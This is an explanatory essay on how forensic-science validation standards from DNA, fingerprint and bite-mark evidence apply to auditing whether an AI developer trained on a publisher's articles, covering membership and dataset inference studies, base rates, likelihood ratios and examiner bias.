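*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Ali Banaei and four colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured how well membership inference works with almost exactly the reference model that auditors normally lack. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final stage. They could repeat that final stage because the institute had released its data and the order in which the model saw them.

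The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same type of source, were similar in length and were about equally predictable to the model before the experiment. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. They then repeated the last stage of training, replacing about 0.2 per cent of the original text blocks with the chosen documents. The reference model was the institute's own model, which had learned from the same data in the same order apart from those blocks.

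For each document, they calculated how much more probable its text was under the new model than under the reference model:

gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_reference(d)

Here L is the average log-probability per token. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents. Neither model had been trained on these documents before, and the new model was then trained once on one document from each pair. That document had the larger gain in 85.4 per cent of pairs. The average difference was 0.0221, so training on a document once made its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average.

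### One document

This effect is real but rarely strong enough to identify a single document. When the researchers set one threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, the test caught only 3.8 per cent of members. Tests that used no reference model caught at most 1.6 per cent.

The test does so poorly because gains vary a lot between documents for reasons other than training. Even among non-members, the standard deviation was 0.029, larger than the average effect of training. Almost any threshold high enough to exclude the non-members therefore excludes nearly all the members too.

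When a test seldom succeeds, PCAST warns, true positives may be so rare that false positives match or outnumber them. PCAST therefore calls it a fallacy to argue, as an auditor might, that the test seldom succeeds but did succeed this time.

Adjusting each score for how much the gain varied from token to token raised the share of members caught from 3.8 to 8.8 per cent. The original score caught 16.5 per cent when each type of document had its own threshold. It caught 52 per cent of StackExchange posts but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. These thresholds are based on few non-members, so the figures are less certain.

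Repetition raised the detection rate even more. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the test detected 6 per cent of the papers that appeared once in the training data, 41 per cent of those that appeared four times and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times. The groups of repeated papers had only about 100 pairs each, too few to confirm that their false positive rate was 1 per cent.

### A collection

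The same weak signal becomes strong evidence when an auditor pools it. The average difference within pairs was about 0.71 times its standard deviation, a ratio that statisticians call an effect size. A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed:

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3, so 13 pairs

The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a collection the developer did use. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their results, the test succeeded in 81 per cent of the draws. A 5 per cent chance of a false alarm is high for an accusation, but lowering it to one in 1,000 takes only about 31 pairs by the same formula.

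These numbers depend on the reference model. With another of the institute's models, trained on the same data in a different order, the test needed 14 pairs instead of 13. With a published version from before the last stage of training, it needed 87. An outsider could get such a version only if the developer released it, and most commercial developers do not.

The choice of comparison documents matters even more. The researchers compared 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts, and neither the papers nor the posts had been in the training data. In more than 99.9 per cent of trials, the test wrongly reported that the model had learned from the papers.

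The reason is that about 90 per cent of the inserted text came from other scientific papers, which made all such papers easier for the new model to predict. Papers it was not trained on gained 0.042 per token, almost twice the effect of training on a particular paper. A chatbot trained on rival newspapers could similarly predict the publisher's articles more easily than, say, blog posts, even if the developer had never accessed the publisher's site. The auditor therefore needs articles of the same kind that were not used in training, preferably from the same newspaper.

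The experiment covers one small model and one stage of its training, and larger commercial models may memorise more or less of each document. Some conditions favoured the test. For example, the researchers used a reference model that no real auditor would have, and they placed documents at the start of a training block, where they also began scoring them. They inserted thousands of documents together, so some of the variation in the gains may come from that rather than from membership inference in general. They chose the main score in advance but added the separate thresholds and the tests on collections later. The figure of 13 pairs therefore applies only to this experiment, and a regulator could not write it into a rule.

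### From an error rate to the chance that a flag is right

Auditors cannot tell from a false positive rate alone, even a well-measured one, how many flagged documents are members. In the FBI fingerprint study, the false positive rate of 0.1 per cent means that examiners wrongly declared a match in about one of every 1,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers. NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, misreports this in an article on the study as one error in every 1,000 declared matches.

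The confusion does little harm in the FBI study, where most pairs matched and 99.8 per cent of the declared matches were correct, but it could do a lot of harm where true matches are rare. In the 2025 study, examiners declared a match for 62.6 per cent of the pairs that truly matched and 0.2 per cent of the pairs that did not. If examiners with those rates compared pairs of which only one in 1,000 truly matched, about three-quarters of the matches they declared would be wrong.

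For an audit, the calculation needs the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate b:

Share of flagged documents that are members = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The table applies this to 100,000 documents, using the single-document result from the OLMo 2 experiment, which was a true positive rate of 3.8 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Base rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged document is a member |
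|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |

In every row, a flag is 3.8 times as probable for a member as for a non-member. This likelihood ratio measures how far a flag should change someone's mind. Multiplying the odds of membership before the test by 3.8 gives the odds after a flag. At a base rate of 50 per cent, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 3.8:1, a probability of 79 per cent. At a base rate of 0.2 per cent, the odds start at 1:499, and a flag raises the probability to only about 0.8 per cent.

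Banaei and colleagues also tried to produce a list of members in which no more than about 5 per cent of the entries were wrong. With the main score, they could not list any documents, even when half of the candidates were members. With the adjusted score, they listed 54 of the 4,832 members on average, along with three non-members.

The regulator and the developer may disagree about the base rate. PCAST notes that some commentators would therefore report only the measured rates and leave the rest to the jury. Many readers would then make the same mistake as NIJ. An auditor could prevent this by giving the result for several base rates, as the table does, and citing any evidence that favours one. For example, a high base rate would be reasonable if the newspaper's server logs showed that the developer's software had downloaded most of the archive.

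### What an audit report should contain

PCAST expects a forensic expert to report the method's false positive rate and true positive rate. Banaei and colleagues similarly propose that researchers making claims about single documents report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and the share of flags that would be correct at a stated base rate. They suggest that researchers who report only an overall score, such as how often members rank above non-members, should describe it as evidence about a collection. PCAST wrote in a later addendum that the acceptable error rate depends on context, so an auditor should report the figures rather than just declare that the test passed.

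| Item | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns one document or a collection, and how much of the collection |
| False positives | The number of errors and non-members tested, with the 95% upper bound |
| True positives | The share of known members that the test caught at the same threshold |
| Inconclusive results | The number, including refusals and failed queries |
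| Comparison | How the auditor chose the non-members and the reference model |
| Base rate | The chance that a flagged document is a member at several base rates |
| Attempts | Every model, document, prompt and score that the auditor tried |

The last item matters because, as with canaries, every extra model tested raises the risk of a false accusation. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each of 20 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. To keep that chance near 5 per cent, the auditor would need a threshold of about 0.25 per cent for each model. If the auditor also tried five different scores on each model and reported only the most striking result, the regulator would need to know about all 100 attempts to judge it. Auditors may be most tempted to leave this item out, because failed attempts look like a waste of the reader's time.

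## Validation studies: what DNA mixtures teach about the limits of a valid method

An accurate error rate can still mislead a regulator if the disputed documents differ from those in the study that measured the rate. DNA analysis has better scientific support than bite-mark or fingerprint comparison, but laboratories have reached badly wrong conclusions by using it on types of samples that no study had covered.

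### One person's DNA

A forensic laboratory compares places in the genome, called loci, where a short sequence repeats. American laboratories used 13 standard loci when PCAST reviewed the method in 2016. The number of repeats varies between people, so the length of the DNA at each locus varies too. Everyone inherits one version of each locus, called an allele, from each parent. The laboratory makes millions of copies of the DNA at each locus and measures their lengths. Two profiles match if they have the same alleles at every locus.

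This leaves little to the examiner's judgement. The machine's measurements typically vary by about 0.05 base pairs (the units of DNA length), and it would have to be off by ten times that much to report the wrong length.

The laboratory can also calculate how rare a profile is. If one allele has a frequency of 10 per cent in the population and another has 20 per cent, about 4 per cent of people carry that pair (2 × 0.1 × 0.2). Multiplying the figures for all the loci typically gives a probability below 1 in 10 billion that an unrelated person has the same profile. Multiplying is safer here than in Rawson's calculation for teeth, because scientists have measured the allele frequencies in several population groups and geneticists have formulas that correct for small departures from independence.

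PCAST found this method foundationally valid. It reached the same conclusion about simple mixtures of two people's DNA, such as those in many rape kits, because the laboratory can separate out the victim's DNA or subtract the victim's known profile. Laboratories still make mistakes, such as swapping two samples, which are far more likely than a coincidental match.

### Several people's DNA

Mixtures of three or more people are much harder to interpret. NIST compares them to several fingerprints left on top of one another, where it may be unclear which ridge belongs to which print. Even two people's DNA can be hard to separate. Suppose a laboratory finds alleles with 10, 12 and 14 repeats at one locus. One person could have contributed 10 and 12 and another 12 and 14, but the same result could come from one person with 10 and 14 and another with two copies of 12. The amount of each allele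 helps to distinguish these possibilities, but not reliably. The copying process also creates false alleles next to real ones, and some alleles from a person who left very little DNA may not show up.

Examiners used to interpret DNA mixtures by asking whether they could exclude the suspect and, if not, what share of the population they also could not exclude. The answer depended heavily on which alleles they chose to count. In a Virginia double-murder case, a prosecutor told jurors that the odds of a chance match to DNA on a glove were 1 in 1.1 billion. The jurors convicted the defendant, who was sentenced to death. PCAST cites a later analysis that put the odds closer to 1 in 2.

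In 2015 Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate some old results after the FBI corrected minor errors in its population data. In one case the match statistic went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36, almost entirely because the laboratories had changed their method of calculation in the meantime, not because of the FBI's corrections. The state's public safety department listed more than 24,000 mixture cases for possible review.

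### The MIX13 exercise

In 2013 NIST sent data from five mock cases to forensic laboratories in the United States and Canada, and 108 returned results. The first case was a mixture of two people's DNA in equal amounts. Every laboratory correctly included the suspect, but Butler (2018), a DNA specialist at NIST, reported that their statistics differed by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

Three of the cases included a suspect whose DNA was not in the mixture. The table shows the laboratories' conclusions about these suspects, as reported in *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (2018).

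| Mixture | Wrongly included | Inconclusive | Correctly excluded | No conclusion reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, in the ratio 6 : 1.5 : 1 | 1 | 33 | 73 | 1 |
| Three people, in the ratio 7 : 2 : 1 | 1 | 14 | 90 | 3 |
| Four people, in equal amounts | 74 | 27 | 7 | 0 |

NIST designed the four-person mixture to mislead. Four people can have up to eight different alleles at a locus, but NIST chose people who together had no more than four at any locus, so the mixture could pass for two people's DNA. It then invented a suspect whose alleles nearly all appeared in the mixture. The organisers acknowledge that this combination is highly improbable in real life. *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (NIST, 2018) adds that the agency did not design the exercise to measure performance rigorously, and that some laboratories skipped the second review they would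 carry out in a real case.

The share of laboratories that included the invented suspect, 69 per cent, is therefore not an error rate for casework. But a laboratory that succeeded with the three-person mixtures would have had no warning that it was about to fail with the four-person mixture. One laboratory analysed the four-person mixture with a program called TrueAllele and correctly found no support for including the suspect.

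### Where the software had been tested

TrueAllele and its main competitor, STRmix, are probabilistic genotyping programs. They calculate how well each of many possible combinations of profiles explains the data, including the amounts of DNA. PCAST called such programs a major improvement, but approved them only for the kinds of mixtures on which published studies had tested them adequately. These mixtures had DNA from up to three people, with at least 20 per cent from the person who contributed least, and enough DNA for the program to work with. For mixtures of two people, the smallest share could be somewhat lower.

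PCAST found little evidence outside that range. For four-person mixtures, its review cites two studies of TrueAllele, with 7 and 17 mixtures, and two of STRmix, with 2 and 3. The programs' developers had carried out most of the published research.

Some forensic scientists thought this too strict. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* objects that PCAST's report is scientifically unsound. John Buckleton, who helped develop STRmix, told PCAST that scientists had analysed many more mixtures without publishing the results. He may well have been right, but a court cannot check unpublished results. PCAST expected the approved range to grow as laboratories published more.

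A validation study of any test, including one for training data, supports the method only for the range of cases the study covered. In a later addendum, PCAST included the complexity of the sample in its definition of a method, so analysing one person's DNA and finding someone who supplied 1 per cent of a three-person mixture count as different methods. By that reasoning, an auditor who has tested dataset inference on a small model and encyclopaedia articles has not yet validated it for a large chatbot and newspaper reports.

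### People v. Hillary

A murder case in New York depended on this rule in 2016. Prosecutors accused Oral Nicholas Hillary of killing 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam. There was a tiny amount of mixed DNA under one of the boy's fingernails. PCAST records that STRmix and TrueAllele produced different results on whether the mixture could include Hillary's DNA.

The judge, Felix Catena, excluded the STRmix result because the New York State Police laboratory had not validated the program internally, as Buckleton himself admitted. STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* quotes the order. Internal validation means testing a program with the laboratory's own equipment and procedures before using it in cases. Catena therefore did not have to decide which program was right, and he acquitted Hillary that September. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam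 murder by New York judge* (2016) blames STRmix for the disagreement, but Cybergenetics makes the competing program, TrueAllele.

New York's highest court has since been more receptive to TrueAllele. In *The People &c. v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), it upheld a finding that scientists generally accept the program's approach. General acceptance does not establish that a program works on a particular mixture. In at least two federal cases, courts excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

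An auditor could fail in the same way as the prosecutors in Hillary's case. Even if a test's inventors have published good results, the auditor still has to show that the test works with the auditor's own prompts, code and choice of comparison documents.

### Audits that met the standard on paper

American laboratories now have a formal standard, ASB 018, for validating these programs. Under it, each laboratory is expected to find out where its software fails and set limits on its use. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five laboratory validation reports on STRmix, treating the reports as audits. They read the standard's requirements as leniently as they could, and all five reports met them but fell well short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

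When laboratories use STRmix in a case, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the mixture, and a wrong estimate can make the result wrong. Two of the reports describe tests in which the laboratory gave the program the true number. The New York City medical examiner's laboratory let its analysts estimate the number, and they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Its report says that a trained analyst would notice certain wrong results and correct them, but the laboratory never tested this.

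Laboratories also mostly chose samples for convenience rather than working out which kinds they were likely to see in real cases. One did not specifically test mixtures of relatives' DNA, which are more likely to produce false matches. The program's developers appear to have done part or all of some validations. None of the reports used the errors found in testing to set limits on the software's use.

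Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters. A laboratory can do that in a paragraph without running a test. The wording matters because at least one federal court has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting a result.

The study has limits. Only one of the five reports claimed to follow ASB 018, and three were older than the standard. STRmix's makers say 91 American laboratories use it, so five public reports may not be typical. Two of the researchers also often testify as experts in cases involving such software. But their main criticism is easy to check against the reports, and it applies directly to AI audits. Researchers who evaluate dataset inference usually give the test a comparison set they know to be suitable, while a real auditor has to find one and may choose an unsuitable set.

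### How dataset inference works

An auditor using dataset inference on the publisher's archive would need a second set of articles that the developer cannot have used. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, describe the method in three steps, which would work like this:

1. The auditor runs both sets of articles through the model and records several membership scores for each article, such as its loss.
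2. The auditor combines these into one score per article, using part of each set to learn which scores best separate the two.
3. On the remaining articles, the auditor tests whether the publisher's archive looks more like training data than the comparison set does.

The last step produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the developer had not used the archive and the two sets were otherwise alike. A small p-value is evidence that the developer trained on the archive only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

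Researchers have often reported a detection when p is below 0.1. Even with a perfect comparison set, an auditor using that threshold would falsely accuse about one in ten developers that had not used the archive. The auditor might accept that error rate when deciding what to investigate further, but it is high for a formal accusation.

### A test with 335 evaluations

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods for detecting whether developers had trained a model on a benchmark, a set of questions that researchers use to compare models. They tested the methods outside the conditions in which researchers had developed them, on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. The methods were right in 201 of 335 evaluations with known answers, or 60 per cent.

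| Method | Correct results | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | The comparison documents differed from the disputed ones, or there were too few of them |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | There was too little text to produce realistic comparison documents |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | Used and unused parts of the same collection got similar scores |

In 220 of the 335 evaluations, the developer had not used the documents. A method that always returned "not used" would therefore have beaten the overall score, although it would have missed every case in which the documents were used. Dataset inference found 23 of the 48 collections that developers had used and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 that they had not, a false positive rate of about 15 per cent.

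Dataset inference performed much better on some models than on others. On the Pythia models, which researchers often use to develop these methods, it was right in 28 of 32 evaluations and produced no false positives. Zarzecki and colleagues then tested it on three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on the practice questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For all three sizes, dataset inference correctly detected this training, but it also wrongly reported that the developers had used the practice questions from two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP.

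The comparison documents in these tests were each benchmark's own exam questions, which look like an ideal match for its practice questions. The researchers suggest that the two sets differed in difficulty, style or how they were put together. A newspaper's published and unpublished articles could differ in similar ways, since editors have reasons for not publishing an article.

CoDeC instead checks whether the model predicts a document better when given another document from the same collection. The extra document usually helps with unfamiliar material, but it may help less, or even worsen the prediction, if the model already learned from the collection. The method could broadly tell training sources from unfamiliar benchmarks, but on the Pythia models it flagged both the parts of every collection used in training and the parts left out. For the publisher, it might indicate that a model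 has learned newspaper writing, but not whether the developer used this newspaper.

The three methods might have done better with careful tuning, because the researchers mostly used default settings. The researchers also tested the methods on benchmarks rather than journalism, so the error rates do not transfer directly to the publisher's case.

### Writing the comparison text by machine

Most publishers have no suitable set of unused articles, and even a comparison set that looks perfect can fail, so some researchers have tried to create one. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled blog posts by a single author and trained a model on some of them. They then used dataset inference to compare two groups of posts that the model had not been trained on. The method gave a false positive for training in all five versions of the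 experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary. They had taken several snippets from each post, and the test probably treated these as independent when they were not.

Post-hoc dataset inference creates comparison text from the disputed documents themselves. The auditor cuts the documents into short snippets, trains a small language model on some of them, and uses that model to generate new endings for the others from their beginnings. Each of these beginnings then has two endings, the author's original and a generated one that the developer cannot have used in training.

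Machine-written text differs from human writing, and that difference could be mistaken for a sign of training. The auditor therefore trains two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the accused model's membership scores. If the second does better, the model's behaviour must contain information that the text does not, which the auditor takes as evidence of training.

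In the original study, the researchers tested the method on 16 types of text, each with a used and an unused collection, and got all 32 right with a threshold of 0.05. They write that every unused collection had a p-value above 0.1, but their results list four between 0.06 and 0.09. At the threshold of 0.1 that Zarzecki and colleagues used, those four would have been false accusations.

Zarzecki and colleagues say they raised the threshold from 0.05 partly because the method was giving high p-values for collections that developers had used. They disclosed the change, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on a choice made after seeing results.

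They also tested the method on collections of 2,000 documents, the same number as in the publisher's archive. It was right in only 12 of 32 evaluations. A generator trained on so little text wrote unconvincing endings that the text-only classifier could easily recognise, so the membership scores added almost nothing. For Hacker News posts, the method missed the collection used in training and flagged the unused one at all four model sizes.

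When the researchers switched to comparison text from a generator trained on far more documents, the method was right in 23 of 32 evaluations, including all eight on Hacker News. The nine remaining errors were all misses. The method may therefore suit a large newspaper group, but an auditor should be wary of using it for a small archive.

### A validation study that a regulator could rely on

PCAST lists criteria for studies that establish whether a forensic method works. The samples must resemble those in real cases, the examiners must not know the answers, and the organisers must fix the design in advance and have no stake in the outcome. Other scientists must be able to see the data, and more than one group should reach similar results. The table adapts these criteria to a test for training data.

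| Requirement | What it would mean for the publisher's case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Collections that the developer of a test model definitely used, and others it definitely did not | Nobody can count the errors |
| Similar models | Comparable size and the same stages of training, including later tuning as a chatbot | A method that works on Pythia makes false accusations about OLMo 2 |
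| Similar documents | News archives of about 2,000 articles, including some with agency copy | A method that works on large collections fails on small ones |
| Independent testers | People with no interest in the tool or the dispute, who do not know the answers | Developers test their own software under favourable conditions |
| Fixed threshold | A cut-off written down before testing, and the same one in the real audit | A change from 0.05 to 0.1 creates four false accusations |
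| Published failures | Every error, and the conditions in which the method should not be used | Laboratories report errors without setting limits |

The testers should also have to choose their own comparison documents, as a real auditor would. Otherwise the study would repeat the mistake of the DNA laboratories that gave their software the true number of contributors.

The requirement for similar models is the hardest to meet, because the largest models with public training data are much smaller than leading commercial ones. A developer could object that no outside study will ever cover its product, and a regulator that fully accepted this objection could never use such a test. Testing the method on models of several sizes would partly answer the objection. If the false positive rate stays low as the models grow, it is more reasonable to expect a low rate on a larger model, though the auditor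 should state that this is an extrapolation. The random sample that Das and colleagues want developers to set aside before training would be a better answer, because it would let independent testers measure the error rate on the commercial model itself.

Łapacz and colleagues have developed a promising way to estimate how much of a collection a developer used, which could help to distinguish the use of 40 articles from the use of 2,000. For most of the models they tested, the estimates were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. But all of these models generate images, and the researchers left out collections that the developer had not used at all, which is the case that matters most to an innocent developer. Their results therefore don't show how often the method would report some use where there was none.

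Regulators may prefer a checklist with a pass mark, which would be simpler than judging a study's range. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, applied one to three detectors for watermarks in AI-written text. Their checklist gives up to five points for each of 12 criteria, such as peer review, testability and documentation. To pass, a detector needs at least 40 of the 60 points and must meet three conditions, one of which is that its error rates are documented.

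A detector called Unigram scored exactly 40 and met all three conditions, so it qualified as conditionally ready for forensic use. It had missed 25 of 30 watermarked texts. Another detector missed only 21 but failed with 37 points. The checklist required documented error rates but not low ones, and points for other qualities made up for poor detection. The sample was small and the texts were only 50 tokens long, so Unigram might do better on longer passages. Tamim and Khan treat the result as a warning about scoring systems. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting a maximum false positive rate and a minimum true positive rate that a method must meet regardless of its total score.

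### Likelihood ratios instead of matches

In *United States v. Yee* (1991), an early case about DNA evidence, Judge John Potter explained why it isn't enough to tell a jury that two patterns match. Without a probability, jurors have no idea how rare a shared pattern is. In the passage that PCAST quotes, he says it could be "as common as pictures with two eyes" or one of a kind, like the Mona Lisa. DNA experts now often answer this with a likelihood ratio, the measure that came to 3.8 for a single flagged document in the OLMo 2 experiment:

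LR = Pr(result if the person contributed DNA) / Pr(result if the person did not)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed, a ratio below 1 supports the claim that they did not, and a ratio of 1 supports neither. For a full profile from one person, the numerator is 1, so a profile that one unrelated person in a million shares gives a ratio of a million. For a mixture, the program might compare two claims: that the suspect and two unknown people left the DNA, and that three unknown people did.

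An auditor can calculate a ratio for a test from a validation study. In Zarzecki and colleagues' evaluations, dataset inference flagged 23 of 48 used collections and 14 of 96 unused ones:

LR = (23/48) / (14/96) ≈ 3.3

If those trials were relevant to the publisher's case, a positive result would be about 3.3 times as probable if the developer had used the archive as if it had not. That is much weaker evidence than "the test detected the archive" suggests. A negative result would be about 0.6 times as probable, so it would help the developer only slightly. With a threshold of 0.1, even if the test caught every developer that had used the archive and had a perfect comparison set, a positive result would be only 10 times as probable.

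The ratio depends on which alternative the auditor considers. Two unrelated people have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of sharing a DNA profile at 13 loci, but for close relatives PCAST puts the chance at around 1 in 100,000. A match could therefore be overwhelming evidence that the DNA came from the suspect rather than a stranger, but much weaker evidence that it came from the suspect rather than his brother. Near-duplicates create the same problem for training data. Long verbatim output may have an enormous ratio when the alternative is that the developer never had the text, but a ratio close to 1 when the alternative is that the developer got it from another site. The auditor should report both ratios.

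The ratio should also allow for mistakes. If laboratory errors produced a false match once in every 10,000 comparisons, a DNA match could not have a ratio much above 10,000, no matter how rare the profile was. An auditor who reports a ratio in the billions is assuming that no mistake, such as a mislabelled file, affected the result.

A validation study can check whether an auditor's ratios are too high. If the ratios are correct, at most 1 per cent of collections that the developer did not use should produce a ratio of 100 or more. If 5 per cent do, the auditor is overstating the evidence.

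An auditor with suitable validation results might write: "This result is about 100 times more probable if the developer trained on the archive than if it trained only on other newspapers' reports of the same events. The estimate comes from tests on models with up to 30 billion weights, and we do not know whether it holds for larger ones." The report should not turn that ratio of 100 into a 99 per cent chance that the developer used the archive, because that would ignore the base rate.

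## Examiner bias

In a good validation study, the people running the test do not know the right answers and have no reason to prefer a particular result. The newspaper publisher's auditor knows which articles are in dispute, probably suspects that the developer used them, and works for the publisher. Any of these could influence the finding without the auditor noticing.

Contextual bias occurs when information irrelevant to the task affects an expert's judgement. For example, a fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may see more resemblance between two prints. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting them. Allegiance is the tendency to favour the side that pays the expert.

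An expert can have all three biases and still be honest. Biased auditors believe their own reports, so threatening to punish false ones does little good. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin et al., 2017) surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries. Most agreed that bias was a problem in forensic science, but few thought it affected them personally. Many opposed the procedures that other sciences use to prevent bias and felt that willpower was enough.

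### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched a database of millions for a match. The search returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print, and two colleagues agreed. The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield left jail the next day.

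The fullest account of the mistake is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Examiners compare points where a ridge ends or splits, and as many as ten points in the Madrid print closely resembled points in Mayfield's. This was an extremely unusual coincidence, but searching millions of prints makes such a coincidence more likely to turn up.

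The examiners then reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's print to decide what else to look for in the blurred Madrid print, and they began to "find" features that were not there. They gave weight to tiny details such as pores, none of which corresponded to the prints of Daoud, the man who had touched the bag. They also explained away differences. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield, so they attributed it to a separate touch, perhaps by another person.

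A stricter numerical rule might not have prevented the examiners' mistake. They believed they had found at least 15 matching points, more than the 12 that many supporters of a fixed minimum ask for. A threshold gives little protection when bias has already affected the numbers it is applied to.

The FBI's rules required a second examiner to verify every identification, but that examiner knew that a colleague had already made one. Some members of an international panel thought this had tainted the verification. The Inspector General was less sure, partly because the verifier had retired and declined an interview. An independent expert appointed by the court, who was not a colleague of the FBI examiners, also wrongly matched the print to Mayfield. This is decent evidence that peer pressure was not the whole explanation. Expectation could still have influenced the expert, who knew the FBI's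 conclusion because the court had asked for a review of it.

The Spanish police also warned the FBI, on 13 April, that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in its identification, without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The examiners had not known that Mayfield was a Muslim when they identified him, but by then they knew this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. One admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a character in washing-machine advertisements. The Inspector General mainly blamed the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence, but thought that what the examiners had learned about Mayfield probably contributed.

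### Experiments on experts

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case to mislead five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within the next year but didn't know when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. A colleague then told the expert that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked the expert to ignore that information and judge the prints.

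Only one expert declared a match again. Three now said the prints came from different people, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

The main weakness is that no comparison group re-examined old prints without the misleading story. Examiners also change their decisions when nothing is biasing them, as *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* points out. Langenburg, in *Bias and Statistics*, summarises a follow-up in which six experts each re-examined eight pairs. Only six of the 48 judgements changed, and two of those changed without any biasing information.

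Dror and colleagues defend their sample of five experts by arguing that if they had tested 45 more and the story had swayed none of them, four in 50 would still have changed their minds. That is a fair reply about sample size, but it assumes that the story caused all four changes. The story also pushed the experts away from a match, so the experiment could produce missed matches but not false accusations. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, likewise found that context made experts more reluctant to declare a match.

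The other well-known experiment concerns a mixture of several people's DNA from a gang rape in Georgia. One attacker had agreed to testify against the others for a lighter sentence, but the law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts reported that they could not exclude one of the men he named. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave the same data to 17 analysts from a single laboratory without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

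The 17 analysts followed the same guidelines and still disagreed, which is good evidence that interpreting DNA mixtures is subjective but much weaker evidence of bias. Kaye (2012) replied in *The design of "the first experimental study exploring DNA interpretation"* that the data do not justify the conclusion that context misled the original analysts. There was only one original result to explain, and one of the 17 reached it without hearing about the case. The original analysts may also have had different training or laboratory rules. A better experiment would have told a randomly chosen half of the analysts about the plea bargain.

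Curley, Munro and Lages (2020), in *An inconvenient truth*, complain that small samples are common in this field. Thirteen of the 21 studies that tested practitioners had fewer than 25 of them. They add that bias may sometimes make experts more accurate. In one experiment, students who heard that a DNA test had found a match became better at recognising fingerprints that matched, though worse at rejecting those that did not.

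Kukucka (2020), in *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones*, answers that accuracy is irrelevant. Somebody with no training could identify fingerprints quite accurately by copying the DNA result, but their opinion would add nothing to it. This is the stronger argument, at least for a regulator. Suppose the publisher's auditor sees server logs showing that the developer's software downloaded the archive, and therefore reads an unclear test result as positive. The auditor may well be right, but the regulator would then count the logs twice, once directly and once through the audit.

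### The auditor's choices

People decide what to put into a scoring program and what to do with the score, and each decision can favour either side, even though the program returns the same score whatever its user hopes for.

| Decision | How it could favour the publisher | How it could favour the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Testing famous stories that other sites copied | Testing obscure reports that few models would memorise |
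| Comparison set | Using newer articles, which are harder to predict | Using rival newspapers' articles that the developer did train on |
| Test | Reporting the one test that flags the archive | Using a test that rarely detects anything |
| Threshold | Loosening it from 0.05 to 0.1 after seeing a p-value of 0.08 | Tightening it to 0.01 after seeing a p-value of 0.03 |
| Prompts | Rewording them until the model produces something similar | Accepting the first refusal |
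| Stopping | Stopping at the first positive result | Stopping after a few failures |

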